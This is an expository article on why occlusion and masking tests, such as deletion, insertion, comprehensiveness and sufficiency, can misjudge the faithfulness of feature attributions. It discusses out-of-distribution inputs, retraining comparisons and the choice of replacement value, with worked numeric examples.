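# Limits of occlusion and masking tests for judging whether feature attributions are faithful

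## How feature attributions are tested by removing parts of the input

A feature attribution scores each part of an input to a machine-learning model by how much that part contributed to the model's prediction. The parts, or features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. People use attributions to find out why a model produced a particular output. A clinician may want to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may want to find the misleading cue behind an error. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, even when a complex model made the decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use these cases in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* to argue that such explanations must be faithful, meaning that they accurately represent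 how the model behaves on the input in question.

The usual way to check faithfulness is to remove the highly scored features and measure how much the model's output changes. These tests, here called masking tests, are simple to run and need no human judges. However, a tester who removes part of a fixed-size input must put something in its place, and the substitute itself may change the output.

### Attributions and the methods that produce them

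A model can be treated as a function f that turns an input x with d features into one number f(x), usually the model's probability or raw score for some class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a vector of d numbers that distributes credit or blame for f(x) among the features.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a standard image classifier, also detected a cow. A heatmap of the attribution over the photograph showed that the high scores for "cow" lay on the one black sheep. Attributions can also score the words in a sentence. If a film-review classifier rates "The acting was superb" as almost certainly positive, an attribution might assign 0.60 to "superb", 0.20 to "acting" and almost nothing to "the" and "was".

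*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) defines most of the methods for computing the scores that recur in this literature. The gradient method takes the slope of f with respect to each feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the output would change if that feature changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the feature's value; in a linear model, the product is the feature's effect on the output. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line to x from a reference input x′ that is supposed to carry no information, such as a plain gray image, and multiplies the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, because slopes can differ sharply between nearly identical images.

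Occlusion, RISE and LIME use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its gradients. Occlusion slides a blank patch across the image and records the drop in output at each position. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times (8,000 for ResNet50) and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible. LIME removes random groups of features, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses the coefficients as scores. All three methods depend on removing features, as do methods based on Shapley values from game theory. A fault in how features are removed can therefore affect an explanation as well as its test.

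Feature attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Someone who runs two methods may well get different attributions and need a way to choose between them.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Choosing the explanation that looks right favors plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the better-looking explanations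 would accompany correct outputs, but the highlights would not reflect the model's reasoning.

In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) tested eight attribution methods on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The methods that agreed best with human highlights did not score best for faithfulness.

A faithful attribution reflects how much a model uses a feature, which can differ from how informative that feature is in the data. Gevaert and colleagues call these model-centric and data-centric importance. A model can ignore an informative feature because others already suffice, or rely on an uninformative one because it has overfitted. Suppose, as in an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, that a classifier has learned to detect cows by the grass around them. A faithful attribution for that classifier scores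 the grass highly, even though most people would point at the cow and a study of the data might well find the animal's shape to be better evidence.

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for an ordinary trained model, so a method's scores cannot be checked against them. Training sets the model's weights automatically, and no designer decides which pixels will count. Human annotators cannot supply the correct scores either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if annotators understood the model well enough to mark the right features, they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, or proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same reason for using proxies with language models, whose decision process is not directly observable, and adds that the proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different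 aspects of faithfulness.

Masking tests rely on the idea that if an attribution correctly identifies which parts of the input mattered, removing those parts should change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this reasoning to the assumption that some parts of an input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They report this assumption without endorsing it.

### Deletion and insertion

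The deletion test on an image runs as follows.

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
2. Run the model on the intact image and record its probability for the class it predicts.
3. Overwrite the top-ranked batch of pixels with a neutral value, run the model again, and record the probability of the same class.
4. Continue down the ranking until none of the original image remains.
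5. Plot the recorded probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A good attribution puts the pixels that the model depends on at the top, so the curve falls early and the area is small. Insertion goes the other way. The tester starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order, highest score first. Here a good attribution makes the probability climb early, and a large area is better. If x₍ₖ₎ is the image after k of K equal steps, then for either test

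area = (1/K) × Σ [f(x₍ₖ₋₁₎) + f(x₍ₖ₎)] / 2, summed over k = 1, …, K.

Suppose a picture of a sheep is cut into four patches (head, fleece, grass and sky), and a model gives "sheep" a probability of 0.90. One attribution ranks the patches, from most to least important, as head, fleece, grass and sky. Another puts the fleece ahead of the head and keeps the rest of the order the same. The outputs below are invented.

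| Steps taken | Deletion, head first | Deletion, fleece first | Insertion, head first | Insertion, fleece first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Area | 0.325 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.663 |

For the head-first deletion curve, the averages of neighboring outputs are 0.70, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. Their mean, 0.325, is the deletion area. The rival's is 0.375, so the head-first attribution does better on deletion, but the rival does better on insertion, by 0.663 to 0.625. The tests disagree because the patches do not contribute independently, which a single ranking cannot show. In this invented model, the fleece alone is better evidence than the head alone, but the head, grass and sky together can largely make up for a missing fleece. Shanklin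 and colleagues prove that, for several pairs of tests, there is some model and input for which the two tests rank two explanations in opposite orders.

Deletion can also remove the least relevant features first. A good attribution then keeps the output high for as long as possible, so a larger area under the curve is better. With the head-first ranking, the output starts at 0.90 and becomes 0.90, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10 as the sky, grass, fleece and head are removed in turn. These are the values in the head-first insertion column, read from bottom to top, because restoring the k most relevant features leaves the same image as removing all the others, provided that both tests use the same filler. *READ* (2026), on explaining video models, omits least-relevant-first deletion because of this equivalence.

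Deleting the most relevant features first does not mirror insertion in this way. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) derives an identity for calculating the area under either the insertion or the deletion curve from the other. The identity covers only deletion that removes the least relevant features first, because the paper's formula for the deletion curve keeps the top-ranked features longest.

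### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the corresponding tests usually compare two inputs at a time and draw no curve. Let R be the set of words that an explanation selects, for example the k words with the highest scores. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

where f is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the prediction weakened once the selected words were gone. For sufficiency, despite the name, a low value is good: the selected words alone nearly reproduce the original output. Applied to the sheep picture with one selected patch, the head has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. The fleece has 0.20 and 0.45. Comprehensiveness favors the head and sufficiency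 the fleece, the same split as between deletion and insertion.

Both values depend on how many words R contains, so DeYoung and colleagues also average them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. They report the result for a random ranking as well, because the scale varies from model to model. On film reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for a ranking by attention weights (internal quantities that some language models use to combine words) and 0.058 for a random ranking. The attention ranking agreed better than LIME with the passages that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. If comprehensiveness is a fair measure of faithfulness, attention was less faithful than LIME here, even though it matched human judgment better.

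### From pixel flipping to current practice

The tests grew out of work on heatmaps for image classifiers. Bach and colleagues had evaluated heatmaps on black-and-white images by flipping individual pixels. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to color photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random values, most relevant first, for 100 steps, which covered 15.7 percent of the image. Their summary was the average drop from the original output:

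average drop = [1/(L+1)] × Σ [f(x₍₀₎) − f(x₍ₖ₎)], summed over k = 0, …, L and averaged over all images,

where L is the number of steps. They called this the area over the perturbation curve, and larger is better. (For the head-first deletion curve above it is 0.54.) On one of their three datasets, heatmaps from the gradient method did worse than a random ordering of the squares.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion tests under those names in 2018, in the paper that introduced RISE. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for occlusion (lower is better). It also scored best on insertion. The deletion result needs some caution because RISE computes its scores by setting pixels to zero, and the deletion test removes pixels in the same way. The ERASER benchmark,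 released in 2019, covers seven text datasets. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures build on work by Samek and colleagues, among others.

These tests are still in common use. Møller and colleagues ranked nine attribution methods on four ImageNet classifiers by insertion area minus deletion area. One of the nine was their own method, which they trained to maximize that kind of score directly. *PhaseWin* (2026) presents a search algorithm for visual attribution and uses faithfulness as its primary criterion, measured mainly by insertion and deletion areas. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, rely on insertion and deletion curves to show that their masks are faithful. The tests are also used on data other than images. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) calls deletion and insertion the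 standard protocol and applies it to 30 sales series, where masking positions in order of attribution degraded the forecast far faster than masking them at random.

### Every removal needs a replacement value

All of these procedures are described as removing features, but most models have no operation for doing so. An image classifier that takes color pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, always computes its output from 150,528 numbers. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 published explanation methods depend on removing features, and noted that removal is harder than just withholding a feature, because most models require every feature to make a prediction. A removed feature therefore needs a replacement value, which many papers call the baseline.

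Testers have replaced removed pixels with many fillers, each with a drawback. Zero is the simplest. It is black in raw pixel values, but the dataset's average color in data rescaled to have a mean of zero. Gevaert and colleagues note that a pixel already close to the average barely changes when replaced with it, so its information may survive. Random values destroy the information more thoroughly but add fine-grained noise. Blurring avoids the noise but may leave the content recognizable. Petsiuk and colleagues used a different filler for each test. They chose a constant value for deletion, since a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings, and a blurred starting image for insertion, since an oval region restored onto a plain background may get classified as a balloon.

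Many language models accept inputs of any length, so a tester can drop words without replacing them, but the shortened text is still a new input. Without "superb", the film review reads "The acting was", a fragment unlike most of what a model trained on complete reviews has processed, and the test records the model's output for that fragment. *READ* tests video both with replacement and without it, once by replacing removed regions with the average of the clip and once by leaving them out of the sequence.

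## Why a drop in confidence can have two causes

A model's output may fall after masking because the masked region held evidence the model was using, or because the masked input is unlike anything in the training data. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels. Suppose it recognizes a camel by the hump and the sand, and does not use the sky. Painting the sky a uniform color removes nothing the classifier uses, but the prediction may still change drastically because no photograph in the training data had a sky like that. An attribution that wrongly ranked the sky first would then do well on the deletion test.

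Attribution methods that work by masking have the same problem. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) describes a case where the classifier's confidence fell when a patch covered the background, even though the background was not important. The resulting heatmap could not distinguish the real evidence from the rest of the picture.

### The argument step by step

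In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) cite fifteen papers that raise this concern. They credit the most concrete version to Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The argument runs as follows.

1. A tester who runs a masking test takes a fall in the output as a sign that the model was using the removed features.
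2. Masked inputs lie outside the distribution of the training data.
3. Training fits the model's outputs on the training data and leaves its outputs on very different inputs unsettled.
4. The output may therefore fall because the masked input is unfamiliar, whether or not the model was using the removed features.
5. A fall in the output, taken alone, therefore does not show that the attribution ranked the right features first.

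Even when unfamiliar inputs contribute to the drop in confidence, the attribution may be right, and most of the drop may come from lost evidence. Unfamiliarity can also make a good attribution look bad, if the output for the original class happens to stay high on a strange input. How much this matters depends on how far the masked inputs lie from the training data and how erratically the model behaves there. Researchers still design their tests around the problem. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) repeats the point that the drop mixes importance with distribution shift, and lists several attempts to separate the two.

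### What counts as an unfamiliar input

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines out-of-distribution data in the usual way, as instances not drawn from the distribution that produced the training data. Neural networks tend to do worse on such data than on data from the training distribution, where they tend to do well.

This definition refers only to the data, and its boundary is hard to draw. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the original images to 80.4 percent at twice the brightness, 55.2 percent at three times and 37.9 percent at four times. There is no obvious point in that series at which the images become out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues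 also cite work showing that, with inputs as large as images, even ordinary test images fall outside the region that the training images span, so strictly only the training images are indisputably in-distribution.

They prefer a definition based on the model, whose scope is the set of inputs on which it gives the right answer. All other inputs are out-of-model-scope. An input can meet one definition but not the other. An overexposed photograph that the network still classifies correctly is outside the distribution but within the model's scope, and an ordinary photograph that it gets wrong is the reverse. Two networks with the same training data can also have different scopes.

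In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) address the model's side of this distinction for masking tests, because an explanation always concerns one particular model. They mask random patches of an image and record the probability the model still assigns to the original class. In one version, they fill the masked patches with pieces of other real photographs, so every part of the resulting image is natural. The probability of the original class still fell steeply, which they attribute to the conflict between the pasted content and the original.

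A model may misclassify a masked image because the evidence for the right answer is gone or because the masked image is unfamiliar, and the error alone doesn't show which. A cleaner comparison removes the same features each time and changes only the filler. Hase and colleagues did this with the language model BERT, which they used to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. They removed the same random words in two ways, either replacing each word with BERT's special mask token or setting the word's numerical representation to zero. Accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with the zeros. Neither filler carries any information about the missing word, so lost evidence cannot explain that difference. Hase and colleagues use such differences in accuracy as a rough measure of how far out-of-distribution each filler takes the input.

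### Two models that agree on all the data

Training can leave a model's output on a masked input undetermined, as a small example shows. Suppose the inputs have two features, x₁ and x₂, and the training data contain only the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with targets 1 and −1. Model A computes x₁ and Model B computes 3x₁ − 2x₂, so both fit the data perfectly. We then remove one feature at a time from the input (1, 1) by setting it to zero.

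| Input | Model A: x₁ | Model B: 3x₁ − 2x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), in the training data | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1), in the training data | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 1), x₁ removed | 0 | −2 |
| (1, 0), x₂ removed | 1 | 3 |

In model A, removing x₁ lowers the output by 1 and removing x₂ doesn't change it. In model B, removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 and removing x₂ raises it by 2. A tester would conclude that x₂ has no effect on A's output but lowers B's.

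This difference is real in the sense that Model B multiplies x₂ by −2 and outputs 3 for the input (1, 0). But the two features are always equal in the data, so B's formula gives the same results there as x₁ alone, x₂ alone, or their average. Nothing in the data suggests that x₂ lowers the output.

Any model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits the data perfectly as long as w₁ + w₂ = 1. Removing x₁ from (1, 1) lowers the model's output from 1 to w₂, a drop of 1 − w₂ = w₁. The data determine only the sum of the weights, so w₁, and therefore the drop, could be any number.

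The starting weights determine the final weights, and therefore the result of the masking test. Suppose training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the squared error. The error depends only on w₁ + w₂, so each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the gap between them stays constant. Starting weights of (0.5, −0.5) lead to (1, 0), which is model A, and starting weights of (2.5, −2.5) lead to (3, −2), which is model B. Starting weights of (0, 0) lead to (0.5, 0.5), which makes the two features look equally important. The masking test correctly measures how each trained model behaves at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the differences it finds between the models come entirely from their starting weights.

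Real features seldom match perfectly, but correlated features still cause a weaker form of the problem. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied permutation importance, which removes a feature from tabular data by shuffling its column and measures how much the predictions worsen. (This is Giles Hooker; Sara Hooker led the image study cited above.) Shuffling breaks the link between columns, so if the data include both gender and pregnancy status, it would produce pregnant men as often as pregnant women, and the model would have to extrapolate to the pregnant men.

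In one simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small neural networks on data in which the target was x₁ plus a little noise. A second feature, x₂, had no influence on the target but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Predictions varied much more between networks away from the data, where many of the shuffled points lie. Random forests, which average many decision trees, made more consistent errors. Their predictions correctly followed x₁ near the data but also depended on x₂ away from it, so the irrelevant feature looked important.

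A larger simulation had ten features with known effects. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked both above three others with the same effect, and often above one with a larger effect. The linear models kept the correct order. Unlike A and B, they were fitted to data in which the two features sometimes differed, which was enough to determine their weights. The error required both correlated features and a model flexible enough that its predictions could vary freely where there were no data. Image classifiers are highly flexible, and neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, so masking tests on images meet both conditions.

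*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) addresses the same problem by restricting the shuffling to reduce extrapolation. The restricted measures were much better at identifying the variables that generated the data.

### The same masking with and without retraining

Hooker and colleagues estimated how much of a drop on real images might come from unfamiliarity. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. They then measured accuracy on the masked test images, first with the original ResNet-50 model and then with new ones they had trained from scratch on images masked in the same way.

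| Test images | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced | Clean | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced | 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

Masking nine tenths of the pixels lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points, to almost zero, when the model was not retrained, but by only 13 points when it was. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original model could not use it.

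The 63-point gap is not an exact measure of unfamiliarity, because the retrained model may have learned to use evidence that the original ignored. Still, the comparison shows that the drop to 0.5 percent is not proof that the removed pixels contained nearly all of the evidence. Hooker and colleagues turned the procedure into a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in which several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

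They also built an artificial dataset in which they knew which features were informative. Each example has 16 features, and only four of them carry information about the label:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with the label determined by whether z is positive.

Here z, η and ε are random numbers drawn separately for each example, while a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only the first four features depend on z. The much larger noise term η affects all 16. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and then removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features, 75 percent of the total, were gone.

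Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining rewarded a completely incorrect ranking. That holds if the ranking is meant to identify which features carry information about the label. The ranking was not as bad as a description of what the fitted model used. A simpler case has two features, x₁ = z/10 + η and x₂ = η. On its own, x₂ contains no information about z. But x₁ − x₂ equals z/10, so a model that subtracts x₂ from x₁ cancels the noise and classifies every example correctly. Setting x₂ to zero leaves the model with only z/10 + η, which gives the right answer about 53 percent of the time.

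The same thing happens with 16 features. The linear model gives weight to the 12 uninformative features because they help to cancel η, and it loses accuracy without them. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features, so it stays accurate. The experiment shows that accuracy can fall steeply even when no information about the label is lost. It is weaker evidence that the test misjudged the model, because the model did depend on the removed features. Gevaert and colleagues distinguish model-centric from data-centric importance, and the ranking was the worst possible only in the data-centric sense.

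### Is the cause really ambiguous for one fixed model?

Hase and colleagues agree that masked inputs are a problem, but not for the usual reason. For a single trained model, they write, there is "no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence". The tester replaced some features, and the replacement changed the prediction. A model trained on masked inputs might have given a different output, but it would have been a different model.

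This objection has force against the retraining comparison, which does switch to a different model. It also fits the two-feature example, where the formula fully explains why model B's output falls from 1 to −2 when x₁ changes from 1 to 0. But it is doubtful whether that fall supports a claim about evidence, because the tester has both removed the 1 and put in a 0, and wants to draw a conclusion about the removal alone.

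Hase and colleagues offer a replacement argument based on Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of social misalignment. An explanation is socially misaligned when it conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect. According to Hase and colleagues, people expect an attribution to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision. They do not expect it to depend on the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, or on the model prior, meaning the tendencies the model has before it learns from the task's data. The data do much to shape the output on familiar inputs, but the model has had no data to learn from for masked inputs, so the seed and the prior have more influence there and affect both the attribution and the test scores.

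Their example is a BERT model that someone has trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure the importance of a word, the tester replaces it with the mask token. Every input has only one word, so every masked input is the same: a lone mask token. The importance of "superb" is then

f(superb) − f(mask token),

and the same second term appears in the score of every other word. The mask token never appears in the sentiment dictionary, so the model cannot have learned f(mask token) from it. Suppose that two training runs both give "superb" a probability of 0.98 of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. (These numbers are invented.) The importance of "superb" is 0.48 in one run and 0.08 in the other, although the models treat the word itself identically.

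BERT sees mask tokens during pretraining on general text, before it is fine-tuned for a particular task. Hase and colleagues count an input as out-of-distribution when it does not come from the fine-tuning data. They treat whatever BERT learned about the mask token during pretraining as part of the prior.

A tester can check this argument without dividing a single drop into two parts. If the argument is right, the results of masking tests will depend on the seed, which the tester can check by training the same model several times with different seeds. The two-feature example is an extreme case of that dependence, and Hooker and Mentch's 100 networks are a milder one.

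The argument rests on a claim about what people expect, which Hase and colleagues suggest without survey evidence. Expectations may also vary with purpose. An engineer repairing one deployed model may want to know about all its quirks, including those that came from the seed. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that seeds also influence behavior on ordinary inputs, so the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is one of degree. Still, for someone who wants to know what a model has learned to rely on, their argument is a good reason to distrust a drop in confidence on inputs that training never covered.

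### Does the effect cancel out when methods are compared?

Most masking tests compare attribution methods with one another, so the unfamiliarity of masked images should do little harm if it affects every method equally. This might be the case if, for example, every method removes 20 percent of the pixels and uses the same filler. Every score would then shift by the same amount, and the ranking of the methods would stay the same.

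Different attribution methods produce masks of different shapes. Gradient-based heatmaps are often speckled, with high scores on scattered pixels. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from one of the network's later layers, gives smooth blobs. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels therefore leaves many tiny holes in the image when the map is speckled, but one solid hole when it comes from Grad-CAM.

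In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) tested whether this matters, using ImageNet and VGG-16, another image classifier. At first, masking pixels at random lowered the output faster than masking them in Grad-CAM's order. Taken at face value, this would mean random pixels were more important than the ones Grad-CAM chose. Of the six attribution methods, the three whose top pixels were isolated from one another consistently beat the three whose top pixels formed connected regions.

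Random masks and Grad-CAM masks also cover different parts of the image, so Wang and Wang ran a second experiment. They selected between 15,000 and 30,000 of Grad-CAM's top pixels and masked these in random order. The masked pixels were scattered but stayed within the region that Grad-CAM marked as important. This lowered the output faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or fully random masking. The advantage over Grad-CAM's order was greatest when about half of the selected pixels were masked, and it disappeared once all of them were, because both procedures had then masked the same pixels. Location and scatter therefore both seem to contribute to the drop, though Wang and Wang acknowledge that they could not vary one while holding the other exactly fixed.

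Blücher and colleagues found a related effect: with simple fillers such as the average color, the model gave less probability to the original class when the masked area consisted of many small patches rather than a few large ones. They also ranked several attribution methods under 40 combinations of filler, patch count and model. Removing the most important features first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, the same two methods always did best on deletion, but which came first depended on the filler. Changing the filler can alter both how much information the masking removes and how strange the result looks, so unfamiliarity may not be the whole explanation. But these results count against the idea that each filler shifts all scores equally.

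Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They tried to put an upper limit on the part of the accuracy loss that comes from artifacts, meaning any loss that does not come from removing information relevant to the model. Let F be the area above the accuracy curve when the most important pixels go first, and U the area when the least important go first. Each is the sum of an information part and an artifact part:

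F = F(information) + F(artifacts)

U = U(information) + U(artifacts)

Only the totals F and U are directly measurable. To learn about the artifact parts, Brocki and Chung applied each mask to the wrong image, after shifting it by a random distance. A mask made for a different photograph says nothing about which pixels matter in this one. Masks of the most and least important pixels should then remove about the same amount of information, so any remaining difference between the two areas, F′ − U′, should come from artifacts alone. If the artifacts are on average as strong on the wrong images as on the right ones, then

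F(artifacts) − U(artifacts) ≈ F′ − U′.

The artifact part of U cannot be larger than U itself, provided that removing information never improves accuracy. It follows that

F(artifacts) ≤ U + F′ − U′.

They found this limit small enough to leave a meaningful ranking when they used blur as the filler and ResNet-50 as the model. All four attribution methods they tested beat a random order, and SmoothGrad came first when they blurred up to 20 percent of the pixels.

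Some of the difference that Brocki and Chung attribute to artifacts may be due to lost information. Neighboring pixels largely repeat one another, so a solid mask may remove more information than a scattered one of the same size, even on the wrong image. The result also covers only one filler and one model. Still, it shows that the effect of artifacts can be small. A tester may get a sound ranking by using a mild filler and comparing methods with large differences between them. Black or average-color pixels and masks of very different shapes make this less likely. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing masking tests often struggled even to separate valid attribution methods from randomly generated maps.

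### Models that saw masked inputs during training

The argument assumes that masked inputs are unfamiliar to the model, which is not true of some models. Developers often train image classifiers on altered copies of the training images to make them more robust. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet50, one trained the standard way and one trained with a newer procedure that altered the images much more heavily. When they covered large parts of a photograph with the average color, the standard version soon stopped predicting the original class. The other version confidently predicted the correct class even on heavily masked images. Blücher and colleagues conclude that it had learned to ignore uniform patches and rely on whatever remained visible.

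For a model like that, a drop in confidence after masking with a uniform color is better evidence that the removed region mattered. To identify such a model, a tester has to examine the model itself, for example by masking random patches and checking how quickly the original class loses probability. Looking at the masked images doesn't help, because the gray squares look equally unnatural to a person whichever kind of model is being tested.

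Developers can also prepare a model by including masked inputs in its training, and Hase and colleagues found that this changed the test scores considerably. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they used random search to find the words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. The average drop, called comprehensiveness, was 55.78 points for ordinary models and 31.62 for models that had trained on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that, when inputs are unfamiliar, it is easier to find some set of words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

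## How the replacement value changes the ranking of attribution methods

Painting over part of an image with black can add evidence for the class that the tester is trying to hide. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells black cats from white cats. Black fur is important evidence for "black cat", so setting the cat's pixels to zero, which makes them black, may leave the model's confidence unchanged or raise it. An attribution that correctly ranks the fur first would then do badly on the deletion test.

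Masking with black may also have no effect on an image whose background is already black, as Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) note in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. Gray or white fillers cause the same problems on other images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses several ways of choosing a replacement value and finds implicit assumptions in each.

### A linear model with two correct rankings

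The ranking can depend on the replacement value even when the model is fully known. For example, the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 7 for the input (1, 4). Suppose x₁ averages 0 in the data and x₂ averages 3. A tester can replace a removed feature with zero or with its average.

| Filler | Drop when x₁ is replaced | Drop when x₂ is replaced | Deletion area, x₁ first | Deletion area, x₂ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
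| Zeros (0, 0) | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Averages (0, 3) | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

A smaller area is better, so x₂ should rank first when features are replaced with zeros, and x₁ should rank first when they are replaced with averages. Both rankings are correct, because x₂ = 4 adds 4 to the output compared with x₂ = 0, but only 1 compared with a typical case. The sensible comparison depends on the feature. Zero is a natural reference for a count of missed payments, but not for a body temperature.

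In any linear model with weights wᵢ, replacing xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). The best deletion order puts the largest of these drops first, because an early drop lowers all the later outputs too. Each replacement value r therefore has its own best ranking, so no choice of r is neutral. This problem arises even with a single model whose formula is known for every input. It is therefore separate from the problem of unfamiliar inputs in the previous section, where two models agreed on the data and differed elsewhere.

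Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, work out what this means for particular attribution methods. On a linear model, the gradient method and SmoothGrad both score feature i as wᵢ. Gradient times input, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients all rank features by wᵢxᵢ, provided that they use zero as their own reference value. Picard and colleagues state two propositions:

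1. If the tester replaces removed features with zeros, the four methods that rank by wᵢxᵢ get the best possible deletion score.
2. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to those features, the gradient method and SmoothGrad get the best possible score.

They add that the same methods are also best for insertion.

The first proposition is correct, although its proof omits a minus sign. The second has the direction reversed. The noise averages ½, so adding it to feature i changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, and the output rises if the weight is positive. To keep the area small, the tester should start with the smallest weight. In the example above, the gradient method puts x₁ first, which gives average outputs of 7, 8.5 and 9. Starting with x₂ gives 7, 7.5 and 9, and therefore a smaller area. The second proposition would hold for noise between −1 and 0. If the noise averaged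 zero, all orders would tie.

Despite the error, the best ranking still depends on the replacement value. With added noise, it depends only on the weights, while with zeros it depends on the weights times the inputs.

### Eleven fillers on real images

Picard and colleagues also ran the deletion test on a ResNet50 model with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used 11 fillers: black, a random color, three kinds of average or median color, two kinds of noise, two ways of shuffling pixels, and two ways of scrambling the image's frequency components. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one filler to another. They also tested nine fillers on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the ranking was just as unstable.

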